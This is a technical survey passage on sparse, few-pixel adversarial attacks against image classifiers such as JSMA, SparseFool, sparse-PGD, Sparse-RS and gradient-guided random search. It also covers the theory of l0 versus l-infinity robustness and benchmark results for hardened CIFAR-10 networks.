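The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues introduced, greedily chooses which inputs to change. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, each round uses gradients to compute two quantities for each pair of inputs $p$ and $q$: $\alpha$, the pair's combined effect on the target class's score, and $\beta$, its combined effect on all other scores. Among pairs that raise the target's score and lower the rest, JSMA picks the one with the largest $-\alpha\beta$ and changes both inputs. It repeats this until the label changes or the budget runs out.

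*Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) calls JSMA the first l0 attack and reports that it succeeded 97% of the time on one vision task, changing 4.02% of the inputs on average. JSMA searches over pairs of inputs, which takes a lot of computation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and so about 4.7 million pairs, while a 224 by 224 colour image has more than 11 billion pairs. JSMA also cannot undo an early choice that turns out badly.

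Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack works in the opposite direction. It starts by allowing changes to every pixel and running the l2 attack. It then restores the pixels that contribute little, keeps them fixed, and runs the l2 attack again on the rest. The final set is minimal in the sense that the attack can't shrink it further, but a different, smaller set may exist.

*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) uses the l1 solution. Simply replacing l2 with l1 in DeepFool fooled a VGG-16 network on almost 100% of ImageNet pictures while changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, but many of those changes pushed colours outside the valid range. Clipping them back into range reduced the success rate to 13%.

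The example with weights 3 and 4 shows how this happens, and how SparseFool avoids it. The l1 solution lowers the second input by 0.5. If that input is only at 0.3, it can fall to 0 and no further, which takes 1.2 off the score of 2. The remaining 0.8 has to come from the first input, which must fall by about 0.27. SparseFool follows this procedure on a large scale:

1. It runs ordinary DeepFool to find a nearby point on the decision boundary, and replaces the boundary there with a flat surface.
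2. It moves the input with the largest weight as far as necessary, or as far as the valid range allows.
3. If the image hasn't reached the flat surface, it crosses that input off and moves on to the one with the next largest weight.
4. If the real label still hasn't changed, because the true boundary curves away, it starts again from the new point.

On CIFAR-10, SparseFool changed 2.4 times fewer pixels than JSMA and ran 15.5 times faster. However, Modas and colleagues gave JSMA a random target class, while SparseFool could move the image towards the nearest other class. They counted any change of label as a success for JSMA, but it still moved the image towards its target class, which might be far away.

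### Projection and smooth substitutes

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) adapts projected gradient descent to a limit of $k$ changed pixels. Its PGD0 attack takes a gradient step on the whole image and clips the colours to the valid range. It then keeps the changes to the $k$ pixels that bring the result closest to the point the step had reached, and restores all other pixels to their original values. This is the correct projection and takes little more than sorting a list. But a restored pixel loses all its progress, so it can enter the set only if a single step gives it a larger gain than the weakest of the $k$ pixels already there. The search therefore tends to get stuck with its early choices.

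The same paper also describes CornerSearch, a black-box alternative that needs no gradients. It starts with the same full search that Roith and colleagues describe, trying each pixel in the eight extreme colours. It then ranks these one-pixel changes by their effect and combines them at random, favouring those near the top of the list and increasing the number of pixels until the label changes.

Another way around the missing slope is to replace the count with something smooth. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, use

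$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001.$$

A change of 0.5 contributes 0.996 to this sum, almost a full count. A change of 0.01 contributes 0.09 and no change contributes nothing, so gradient descent can lower the sum by shrinking small changes. It rarely makes them exactly zero, though, and a perturbation with many tiny changes would still count as large. σ-zero therefore deletes every change below a threshold, which starts at 0.3. The threshold rises when the current image fools the network, forcing the attack to use fewer changes, and falls when it doesn't. Over 1,000 steps the search moves back and forth across the decision boundary, and it keeps the sparsest successful perturbation it has found.

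Cinà and colleagues report the median size of the change and success rates at several budgets, which together show much of how success varies with budget. Their attack, σ-zero, counts changed colour values instead of pixels, and this affects comparisons. In the 2026 tests, which scored it by pixels, σ-zero was much weaker than the best attacks on hardened CIFAR-10 networks. On ImageNet, with a budget of 50 pixels, it matched the newest attack on two of five networks.

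Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, remove the mismatch by counting groups. Their attack, ATOS, charges each group of values

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\text{sum of squared changes in the group}}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

When $\sigma$ is very small, any change to a group adds nearly 1 to the total, and further changes within that group add almost nothing. If each group holds the three colour values of one pixel, the total approximates the number of changed pixels. If the groups are overlapping square windows, such as 4 by 4 pixels on CIFAR-10, the perturbations with the smallest totals form compact blobs. These blobs resemble a sticker or a patch of dirt more than scattered dots do, and they show more clearly which part of a picture the classifier depends on.

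ATOS begins with a large $\sigma$, for which the penalty is convex and behaves like a squared length, and then shrinks $\sigma$ in stages to introduce sparsity gradually. It has a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but when an attempt fails, the algorithm starts over with more weight on fooling the network and may change more pixels to succeed. The number of pixels changed is therefore a better basis for comparison than the success rate.

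### Sparse-PGD, random search and their ensemble

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) fixes PGD0's problem of losing progress by storing pixel locations and colour changes separately. It writes the perturbation as $\delta = p \odot m$, where the array $p$ holds a proposed colour change for every pixel and the mask $m$ is 1 at the $k$ pixels in use and 0 elsewhere. Each pixel also has a continuous score. Gradient steps adjust the scores, and the $k$ pixels with the highest scores form the mask. Scores carry over from one step to the next, so a pixel outside the mask can enter it later.

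Sparse-PGD can update the colours using either of two gradients. The projected gradient adjusts only the pixels in the mask, which refines the current choice, while the unprojected gradient adjusts every pixel, so that a pixel already has a useful colour when it enters the mask. Neither is better on every network. If the mask stays the same for three steps and the attack still hasn't succeeded, sparse-PGD draws new random scores. Zhong and Liu also extend the method to rows, columns and patches by using the mask to mark where a fixed shape goes.

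*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) uses no gradients. The attack starts by setting $k$ random pixels to random extreme colours. At each step it swaps some of them for new random pixels, runs the network, and keeps the swap only if the margin falls. It swaps many pixels at first and fewer as the search goes on. The same method also works for patches and for frames around a picture.

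Sparse-RS is simple, but it outperformed two attacks that had full access to the gradients. With a budget of 50 pixels, a VGG network for ImageNet misclassified 98.2% of images after Sparse-RS, compared with 87.0% after PGD0 and 42.6% after a version of JSMA. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled the network on every image after an average of 171 queries. Differential evolution took tens of thousands of queries per image, though it could change only one pixel, which is far harder. Croce and colleagues conclude that continuous optimisation handles a pixel budget poorly because the constraint is too discrete.

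Zhong and Liu then combined the methods in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. It runs unprojected sparse-PGD, projected sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS in that order, each for up to 10,000 iterations. Like AutoAttack, it gives each attack only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used. With a budget of 20 pixels, one of their hardened CIFAR-10 networks kept 54.0% robust accuracy against SparseFool, 29.3% against PGD0, 9.9% against projected sparse-PGD, 7.0% against Sparse-RS and 6.1% against the ensemble. SparseFool does not strictly control the number of pixels, so a hard budget puts it at a disadvantage, but the gap between PGD0 and the stronger attacks is also large.

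### How far can an attack trust the gradient?

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, from November 2026, treats all these attacks as local search to explain why an attack without gradients can beat one that has them, and why neither makes the other redundant. The attack's current state is a set of $k$ pixels and their colours. One rule proposes a new state and another decides whether to move there. Sparse-PGD computes its proposals from the gradient and accepts all of them. Sparse-RS proposes at random and accepts only proposals that lower the loss. The description fits these two best, and it fits CornerSearch poorly because CornerSearch draws each combination afresh instead of improving on the last.

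A short calculation bounds how wrong the gradient can be about one pixel. Let $g_i$ be the slope of the margin with respect to pixel $i$'s three colour values, $v$ the change to that pixel, and $\Delta m$ the true change in the margin. The gradient predicts $g_i \cdot v$. Suppose that $\lambda_i$ limits how fast the slope itself can change as the colour changes. Partway through the change, after a fraction $t$ of it, the slope is off by at most $\lambda_i t \|v\|$. Adding up these errors along the way gives

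$$|\Delta m - g_i \cdot v| \;\le\; \int_0^1 \lambda_i\, t\, \|v\|^2\, dt \;=\; \frac{\lambda_i \|v\|^2}{2} \;\le\; \frac{3\lambda_i}{2}.$$

The last step holds because none of the pixel's three colour values can change by more than 1. If the gradient predicts that the margin will fall by 2 and $\lambda_i$ is 1, the margin must fall by at least 0.5. If $\lambda_i$ is 2, the error can reach 3, so the margin might rise by 1. For a pixel that changed by only 8/255 in each colour, the bound on the error would be about a thousand times smaller. An l-infinity attack can also take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one, while a pixel swap makes the whole change at once.

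The bound doesn't give the size of the errors in practice, because nobody estimated $\lambda_i$ and networks built from rectified linear units have kinks where the slope jumps. The paper therefore measured the errors directly. It stopped searches before steps 100 and 1,000, tried every possible single-pixel addition on the still-unbroken images, and compared the predicted effects with the true ones. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean none. Before step 1,000, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine hardened CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. On two networks trained against sparse-PGD itself, it was −0.29 and −0.13, so the gradient tended to rank the additions in the wrong order.

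The pixels ranked highest by gradient could be the worst ones to add. On one hardened ImageNet network, the top 0.1% of candidates were predicted to lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but they raised it by 0.020. Gradients were more useful for choosing which pixels to remove. On the four hardened ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for removals and 0.06 to 0.12 for additions. Gradients also helped somewhat in choosing colours. On the RobustBench CIFAR-10 networks, the extreme colour chosen by gradient was the best of the eight in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

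These figures may understate how much gradients can help, because the sample no longer included images that a gradient-guided search breaks early. But they describe the stage that matters for a strong attack, when only the hard-to-break images are left.

### Propose with the gradient, check with the loss

The attack that came out of these measurements is Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). It works as follows:

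1. Choose $k$ random pixels and random colours, run the network, and compute the margin and the gradient.
2. Score each unused pixel by how much the gradient predicts it would lower the margin in its best extreme colour. Score each pixel in use by how much it seems to contribute now.
3. Draw some pixels to add and equally many to remove. High-scoring candidates have a better chance of joining, and weak contributors have a better chance of leaving.
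4. Give the new pixels the extreme colours that the gradient recommends.
5. Run the network on the result. Keep the swap only if the true margin falls.
6. After a rejection, set the pixels just tried aside until some swap succeeds, so that the search doesn't keep returning to the same few.

A temperature setting controls how closely the draw follows the scores. For additions it is 4, so a pixel that scores two standard deviations above the average is only about 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For removals, where the scores are often more reliable, it is 1, and a pixel with that score is about 7.4 times as likely to be drawn.

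The fifth step makes the largest difference, and the paper explains it with a simplified example. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels and the attacker may change 20. Fifty of the pixels are helpful, and the attack succeeds if the 20 changed pixels include at least ten of them. The gradient gives no information about which pixels are helpful.

An attack that accepts every step then tests one uninformed set of 20 after another. The chance that a given set contains ten helpful pixels is at most

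$$\binom{20}{10}\left(\frac{50}{1024}\right)^{10} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-8},$$

or about one in 70 million. A search that keeps only improvements holds on to what it has found. If it starts with no helpful pixels and swaps one pixel at a time, any swap that brings in one of the fifty is an improvement, and a random choice among the 1,004 unused pixels does so about once in 20 steps. Later improvements are rarer. With nine helpful pixels in place, a swap has to remove one of the eleven useless pixels and add one of the 41 remaining helpful ones, which takes about 45 steps on average. The ten waiting times add up to about 300 steps.

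The example assumes that each helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount and that the effects add. In real networks, the effects were nearly additive for a single swap. The sum of the separate effects of an addition and a removal had a correlation of 0.95 to 1.00 with the effect of doing both. Ten or twenty changes may not add up as neatly, so the contrast between 70 million and 300 explains the mechanism better than it predicts running times.

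In the experiments, GRS failed on 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more of the images when it was changed to accept every proposal. No other single change mattered nearly as much. Using random colours instead of the recommended ones raised the failure rate by 0.9 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10, and choosing pixels uniformly raised it by 0.5 to 1.3. Using no gradient at all raised it by 1.3 to 5.9 points.

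An attack can accept every step and still work well. On one hardened CIFAR-10 network, projected sparse-PGD, which accepts every step, left 9.4% of images unbroken, while GRS without the check left 26.1%. Sparse-PGD builds up its scores over many steps, whereas GRS makes loose random draws and needs the check to filter them. But on the two networks trained against sparse-PGD, the gradients are misleading, and sparse-PGD leaves at least 75% of images unbroken, far more than Sparse-RS does.

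GRS also takes less compute than the Sparse-AutoAttack ensemble. If a backward pass, which computes the gradient, counts as two forward passes, 10,000 steps of GRS take the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image. Sparse-AutoAttack takes up to 70,000: 30,000 for each of its two sparse-PGD runs and 10,000 for Sparse-RS. On CIFAR-10, GRS ran 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than the ensemble's three attacks combined, but that timing included every attack on every image. The ensemble normally skips images that an earlier attack has broken, so the speedup in normal use is probably smaller.

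On 17 of 18 main test settings, GRS was either stronger than the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble or within one percentage point of it. Across the CIFAR-10 tests, GRS succeeded on 455 images where sparse-AutoAttack failed, and sparse-AutoAttack succeeded on 263 where GRS failed. Testing with either attack alone therefore overestimates robust accuracy, so an evaluator with enough compute should run both.

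## Why does resistance to small changes everywhere not protect against a large change in one place?

Adversarial training with a limit of 8/255 per pixel never includes the large changes that few-pixel attacks make, so the resulting robustness to faint changes does not guarantee robustness to large ones. In some simple mathematical models the two kinds of robustness conflict, because the inputs most resistant to faint changes are the easiest to get misclassified with a single large change.

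### Two sets with almost nothing in common

The set of perturbations within an l-infinity limit of 8/255 and the set of one-pixel perturbations overlap, but neither contains the other. Turning one pixel from black to white far exceeds the l-infinity limit, while adding a faint pattern over the whole image changes more than one pixel. The only perturbations in both sets change one pixel by at most 8/255 in each colour channel.

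Attacks in different norms can produce perturbations that violate each other's limits. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) reports that in all four test settings, none of the l1 attack's perturbations met the l-infinity limit, or vice versa. The overlap depends on the limits, however. Every perturbation from the l2 attack met the l-infinity limit in two of the settings, but only 0.3% and 16% did in the other two.

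A guarantee in one norm can be converted to another norm, but the result may be too weak to use. No single value can change by more than the Euclidean (l2) length of the whole perturbation, so a network that resists every l-infinity change of 8/255 also resists every l2 change of 8/255. Changing one pixel from black to white produces an l2 change of 1.73, which is 55 times as large. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses conversions like this to extend its theoretical guarantees from l2 to l1 and l-infinity. This doesn't work for l0, because limiting a perturbation to one changed value doesn't limit its length.

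### How the weights are spread

A linear classifier shows what robustness to faint changes leaves open. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of $n$ values with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$. An l-infinity attacker with limit $\epsilon$ adds up small shifts in every value, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out. An attacker who may change only one value picks the one with the largest weight and can move it by at most 1, from one end of its range to the other. The largest possible shifts in the score are

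$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^n |w_i| \quad \text{(every value by } \epsilon\text{)}, \qquad \max_i |w_i| \quad \text{(one value by 1)}.$$

With 3,072 equal weights $w$ and a limit of 8/255, the l-infinity attacker moves the score by about $96w$ and the one-value attacker by $w$. If all the weight is on one value, the l-infinity attacker moves the score by only $0.031w$, and the single change is about 32 times stronger. Three classifiers with the same total weight of 100 make the contrast clearer:

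| How the weight is spread | Every value changes by up to 8/255 | One value changes by up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 3,072 values | 3.14 | 0.03 |
| Evenly over 32 values | 3.14 | 3.13 |
| All on one value | 3.14 | 100 |

If the correct class leads by 4, all three classifiers withstand the l-infinity attack, but changing one value can still erase the last one's lead. An l-infinity test can't detect this, because its result depends only on the total weight and the lead.

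*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, gives the general rule that when an attacker's change is limited in the $l_p$ norm, its effect on the score depends, to a first approximation, on the dual norm $l_q$ of the weights, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ norms are each other's duals. Against a linear classifier, an $l_1$ attacker with a limit of 1 does best by putting the whole change on the input value with the largest weight, which makes it exactly as strong as the one-value attacker. Theorists therefore often use $l_1$ changes to study sparse attacks.

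Training can also push the weights towards the last row of the table. To resist l-infinity changes, a linear classifier needs a large gap between the classes' scores relative to its total weight. It can achieve this most easily by putting weight on the inputs that differ most between the classes. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in one input and by 0.1 in another. A gap of 2 between their scores takes a weight of 2 on the first input or 20 on the second. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) found that l-infinity adversarial training sets many weights to zero, with results very similar to Lasso, a standard method that penalises the sum of the absolute weights.

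Protection against sparse changes calls for the opposite. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, point out that the best penalty against an l1 attacker applies to the largest weight, which makes the weights more even. They measure evenness as

$$E = \frac{\sum_i |w_i|}{n \max_i |w_i|},$$

which is 1 for equal weights and $1/n$ when one weight carries everything. For a CIFAR-10 image and a limit of 8/255, the l-infinity attack is $96.4E$ times as strong as the one-value attack. The two are about equal in the table's middle row, where $E$ is roughly 0.01.

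Demontis and colleagues tested this on spam filters and detectors of malicious PDF files, where an attacker wants to alter as few words or keywords as possible. The classifier with the penalty on its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly as the number of altered features grew. They ran only l1 and l2 attacks, so the experiment supports the claim that even weights help against sparse changes but doesn't measure how much those weights weaken the classifier against l-infinity changes.

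### One strong feature and many weak ones

These calculations apply only to linear classifiers. Tramèr and Boneh proved a conflict that holds for every possible classifier, on data from an artificial two-class problem. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has one strong feature $x_0$ and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1 - p_0 \end{cases} \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

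Each weak feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $\eta$ for one class and $-\eta$ for the other. With $\alpha = 2$ and 10,000 weak features, $\eta$ is 0.02, so the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. The sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

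A classifier that uses only the strong feature is safe from any l-infinity change smaller than 1, but fails if an attacker flips that feature. A classifier that adds up the weak features isn't affected by the flip, but an l-infinity attacker can defeat it by shifting every weak feature by $2\eta = 0.04$, which takes the average sum from 200 to −200.

Could some cleverer combination resist both attackers? Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 1 rules this out for an l-infinity limit of $2\eta$ and an l1 limit of 2. For every classifier $f$,

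$$\frac{1}{2}\Bigl(\text{error}_{\infty}(f) + \text{error}_{1}(f)\Bigr) \ge \frac{1}{2},$$

where the two terms are its error rates under the l-infinity and the l1 attack. If a classifier errs on only 10% of examples under one attack, it must err on at least 90% under the other. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1 has an error rate of 50% under each, so nothing beats it on average. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs of attacks mutually exclusive perturbations.

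The proof constructs two altered examples that no classifier can tell apart. The first is an example from class +1 with $2\eta$ subtracted from every weak feature. Its weak features then look like those of class −1, while its strong feature still looks like class +1. The second is an example from class −1 with the sign of its strong feature flipped, which is a change of 2 and produces the same combination of features. The two altered examples follow the same distribution but have opposite correct labels, so an answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

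To turn this into a bound, let $p_{+-}$ be the probability that $f$ answers +1 when the strong feature looks like class +1 and the weak ones like class −1, and let $p_{-+}$ be the probability that it answers +1 in the reverse case. Averaged over the two classes, the accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p_{+-} - p_{-+}) \quad \text{after the l-infinity change}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p_{-+} - p_{+-}) \quad \text{after the flip}.$$

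These always add up to 1, and so do the two error rates. An attacker who chooses the most damaging perturbation for each example does at least as well as these fixed methods, so the average error can't fall below one half.

The theorem concerns an l1 attacker, who can spread the change over many input values, and real l1 attacks can do this with little loss of success. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the total limit of several l1 attacks the same but capped the change to each value. Across 18 combinations of attack, data and ordinary network, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success with caps of at most 32/255. On one CIFAR-10 network, an attack with an l1 limit of 4 succeeded on 96.0% of images without a cap and 92.7% with a cap of 16/255. With that cap, the attack must change at least 64 values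 to use its full l1 limit. Results varied more on adversarially trained networks. A result about l1 attacks therefore doesn't automatically apply to an attacker who can change only a few pixels.

Tramèr and Boneh's bound also holds for an attacker who may change one input by up to 2, because the l1 attacker in their proof changes only the strong feature. If the attacker could change one input without limit, even the sum of the weak features would fail, because one enormous value can outweigh all the others. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, note that every linear classifier fails completely against such an attacker. Images are safer in this respect because each colour value must stay within a fixed range.

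### How much depends on the limits?

The conflict in Theorem 1 depends on an l-infinity limit large enough to reverse the weak features completely. In an appendix, Tramèr and Boneh reduce it from $2\eta$ to $1.5\eta$, with $\alpha = 2$ and a strong feature that is right 97.7% of the time. Even with the l1 limit raised from 2 to 3, a classifier can now resist both attacks on at least 65% of examples:

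$$f(x) = \text{sign}\left(3\,\text{sign}(x_0) + \frac{2}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{i=1}^d x_i\right).$$

For a typical example of class +1, the strong feature contributes 3 and the weak features together contribute 4 on average. The l-infinity attacker can reduce the weak features' contribution by 6, which leaves an average total of 1. Flipping the strong feature's sign changes its contribution from 3 to −3, which also leaves an average total of 1. At the original limit of $2\eta$, the l-infinity attacker would reduce the total by 8, to an average of −1. The classifier withstands even larger changes to the strong feature because it uses only that feature's sign.

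An attacker who is allowed to mix the two methods can still prevent any classifier from doing better than guessing. With two thirds of the l-infinity budget and one third of the l1 budget, the attacker can set the strong feature to zero and cancel the average signal in all the weak ones, which leaves no information about the label.

Delgosha and colleagues found a similar tension in a model where the attacker may change $k$ inputs by any amount. Their classifier multiplies each input by its weight, discards the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest products, and adds up the rest. In one example with $d$ inputs, the first is more informative than any other. The classifier can withstand up to roughly $d^{1/3}$ changed inputs if it uses the first input, and up to roughly $d^{1/2}$ if it ignores it. For a million inputs, these limits are roughly 100 and 1,000. Using the most informative input does more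 harm than good here because an attacker gains so much by changing it.

These thresholds leave out logarithmic factors and apply when $d$ is very large. In a simpler example where all inputs are equally informative, the formula guarantees only that the error is below about 81% for 3,072 inputs and one changed value, a bound worse than random guessing between two classes. The model helps explain why strong features are a liability, but it can't predict how many pixels a classifier of small photographs should withstand.

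### Do photographs force the same conflict?

Tramèr and Boneh caution that their distribution is much simpler than real data and need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable. The strong feature in their distribution is a single input, whereas a strong clue in a photograph, such as the outline of a ship, covers many pixels. Recolouring one pixel leaves the rest of the outline in place, so a network could depend heavily on the outline without giving any one pixel much influence.

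Their CIFAR-10 experiments also show less conflict than the theorem does. A network trained on l1 attacks with a limit of 7.8 classified 66.2% of images correctly under those attacks and 53.4% under l-infinity attacks with a limit of 4/255. Its average error was about 40%, compared with 90% for guessing among ten classes. A change to one pixel has an l1 norm of at most 3, so the limit of 7.8 covers every possible change to two pixels. The figures come from attacks and may overstate robustness, but they suggest that one network can resist moderate changes of both kinds.

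Training against l-infinity attacks alone was much less useful. The network classified 71.0% of images correctly under l-infinity attacks, but only 16.4% when the attacker could use either the l-infinity or l1 attack, whichever worked on each image. Robustness to faint changes didn't carry over to l1 changes, though the experiment gives no reason to think a network can't resist both.

Human vision is further evidence that the two kinds of robustness are compatible. Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, argue that humans easily recognise a natural image after a few of its pixels have changed. They cite no experiment, but the claim is hard to doubt for one or two pixels in an ordinary photograph. People also usually give the right label when every pixel changes by at most 8/255. Since human vision resists both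 kinds of change on most photographs, nothing in the photographs themselves makes this impossible.

Pal and colleagues also prove a condition under which a robust classifier must exist. Suppose each class has a region containing nearly all its images. If these regions still hardly overlap after each has grown by twice the attacker's budget, some classifier resists the attack on nearly all images. The theorem holds for l0 and other distances, but it doesn't show that ordinary training will find that classifier.

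Some evidence suggests that l-infinity training might even help against sparse attacks. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that l1-type attacks generally changed more values on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones, and concludes that this training "increases robustness particularly against sparse perturbations". The evidence is indirect, because an l1 attack limits the total change, not the number of values changed. Shirian and colleagues' results show that such an attack may succeed in several ways, some much more concentrated than others. An evaluator therefore has to limit the number of changed pixels to find out whether a few are enough to fool the network.

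### Do l0 and l-infinity limits control where the change falls?

Kotyan and Vargas (2022), in *Adversarial robustness assessment*, recommend testing every classifier with both l0 and l-infinity attacks. They argue that these norms constrain how the change is distributed across the image, while l1 and l2 do not. An l0 limit caps the number of pixels that can change, and an l-infinity limit caps the change to each pixel. An l1 or l2 limit caps only the total change. An attacker might distribute that total so that even a person could no longer recognise the picture, in which case a wrong answer would be weak evidence of a fault in the classifier.

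A limit on the total does leave the attacker more freedom, but the difference is smaller than the argument implies. An l0 limit of ten restricts how many pixels change but not which ones, so all ten could fall on the most important detail. An l1 limit somewhat restricts concentration. With a limit of 4, at most four values can change by the full range, and at most eight by half of it.

Kotyan and Vargas support their case with a picture that became unrecognisable after a change with an l2 norm of 356, on the 0-to-255 scale. They compare this with 765, which they give as the largest l2 change possible in one pixel, but 765 is the l1 norm, $3 \times 255$. The correct l2 value is $\sqrt{3} \times 255 \approx 442$, which is still above 356. The damage is surprising for a change of this size, though. Over the picture's 3,072 values, the root-mean-square change is 6.4 steps, less than an l-infinity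 limit of 8 allows everywhere. If the attacker concentrated the change instead, it couldn't take two values from 0 to 255. A picture of that size would need very little contrast to become unrecognisable this way, and an l-infinity attack could do similar damage to it.

Limits on l0 and l-infinity do not guarantee that a picture keeps its meaning either. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes that would make people read an MNIST digit differently. Their l0 method succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, with success meaning that at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. The successful changes altered a median of 25 of the 784 pixels. With an l-infinity limit of 0.4, changes that one of the researchers made by hand succeeded 88% of the time. Kotyan and Vargas use much tighter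 limits, at most ten pixels for l0 or 10/255 for l-infinity, which probably preserve the label of colour photographs in most cases. But these limits preserve the label because they are small, and a small enough l1 or l2 limit would do the same.

Their measurements are a better reason to use both attacks. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, ten-pixel attacks fooled a ResNet 85% of the time and l-infinity attacks at 10/255 fooled it 83% of the time, but for about 17% of the images only one of the two attacks worked. Against CapsNet, an unusual network that groups its units into "capsules", ten-pixel attacks succeeded 57% of the time and l-infinity attacks 97%. CapsNet was therefore more robust than the ResNet to ten-pixel attacks but less robust to l-infinity attacks, so the networks' ranking depended on the norm.

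## Do networks hardened against small changes resist few-pixel attacks?

Training a network against norm-bounded changes makes it harder to fool with a few pixels, but an attacker who can change 20 or 30 pixels of a small photograph still succeeds almost every time. In tests from November 2026, nine CIFAR-10 networks trained this way correctly labeled only 3% to 12% of images after an attack on 20 of the 1,024 pixels. The same networks correctly label 56% to 84% of images under attacks within the norm bound used in their training.

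*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested networks from RobustBench's public collection, five trained to resist l-infinity changes of 8/255 and four trained to resist l2 changes of 0.5. The researchers attacked each network with GRS, their gradient-guided random search, and with the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble, allowing each attack up to 10,000 steps per image. They used 2,000 test images for the smaller networks and 1,000 for the WideResNets (wider versions of the ResNet) and the XCiT (a type of vision transformer). They had tuned GRS on other images. After each success, they ran the network again and confirmed that the label was wrong, that no more than 20 pixels differed and that every colour was valid.

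The table shows these results beside each network's published scores. The scores for the l-infinity networks are on the RobustBench leaderboard, and those for the l2 networks are in the list that Croce and colleagues distribute with the collection. Each network is named after its lead author.

| Network | Bound used in training | No attack | Attack within that bound | 20 pixels, GRS | 20 pixels, GRS and sparse-AutoAttack |
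|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal PreAct ResNet-18 | l-infinity | 87.4% | 58.5% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| Sehwag ResNet-18 | l-infinity | 84.6% | 55.5% | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Cui WideResNet-28 | l-infinity | 92.2% | 67.7% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Wang WideResNet-28 | l-infinity | 92.4% | 67.3% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Debenedetti XCiT-S12 | l-infinity | 90.1% | 56.1% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Rade PreAct ResNet-18 | l2 | 90.6% | 76.2% | 7.9% | 6.4% |
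| Sehwag ResNet-18 | l2 | 89.8% | 74.4% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| Wang WideResNet-28 | l2 | 95.2% | 83.7% | 7.5% | 6.2% |
| Rebuffi WideResNet-28 | l2 | 91.8% | 78.8% | 11.8% | 11.1% |

The last column counts only images classified correctly under both attacks, so it is the tightest upper limit on the true robust accuracy. The published scores come from the full set of 10,000 test images, while the few-pixel figures come from samples of 1,000 or 2,000. Chance could move the few-pixel figures by one or two points either way, far less than the gaps in the table. Wang's l-infinity network, for example, gets about two thirds of images right under attacks within 8/255, but only 31 of 1,000 when GRS may change 20 pixels.

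The Cui and Wang networks lead the other three by about nine points under l-infinity attacks but score lowest when 20 pixels are changed. The differences among the lowest scores are too small, and the networks too few, to show that l-infinity robustness does any harm, but the results do show that the leaderboard is a poor guide to few-pixel robustness.

These results don't settle whether l2 training is the better choice. Wang's l2 network kept 7.5% against GRS, compared with 3.1% for the l-infinity version, but the results for Sehwag's two networks are mixed. The l2 version did better against GRS (6.4% to 5.0%) but worse against sparse-AutoAttack (4.7% to 7.6%).

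All of these figures depend on using a strong attack. GreedyPixel, which fixes the order of its pixels at the start, would leave Wang's l-infinity network with an apparent robust accuracy of 48.2%. PGD0 would leave it with 25.7%, and σ-zero with 18.8%. Searching beyond 10,000 steps makes much less difference. A slightly simpler version of GRS, run for 23,000 steps, reduced the same network's robust accuracy to 2.5%.

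### How much does norm training help?

An ordinary network is far easier to fool. With five pixels changed, an undefended PreAct ResNet-18 kept 6.0% robust accuracy, and with ten it kept 0.1%. Gowal's network has the same architecture, and Sehwag's is a close relative, so they make a reasonable comparison:

| Network | 5 pixels | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels | 30 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
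| Ordinary | 6.0% | 0.1% | at most 0.1% | at most 0.1% | at most 0.1% |
| Gowal, l-infinity | 45.2% | 22.5% | 9.5% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
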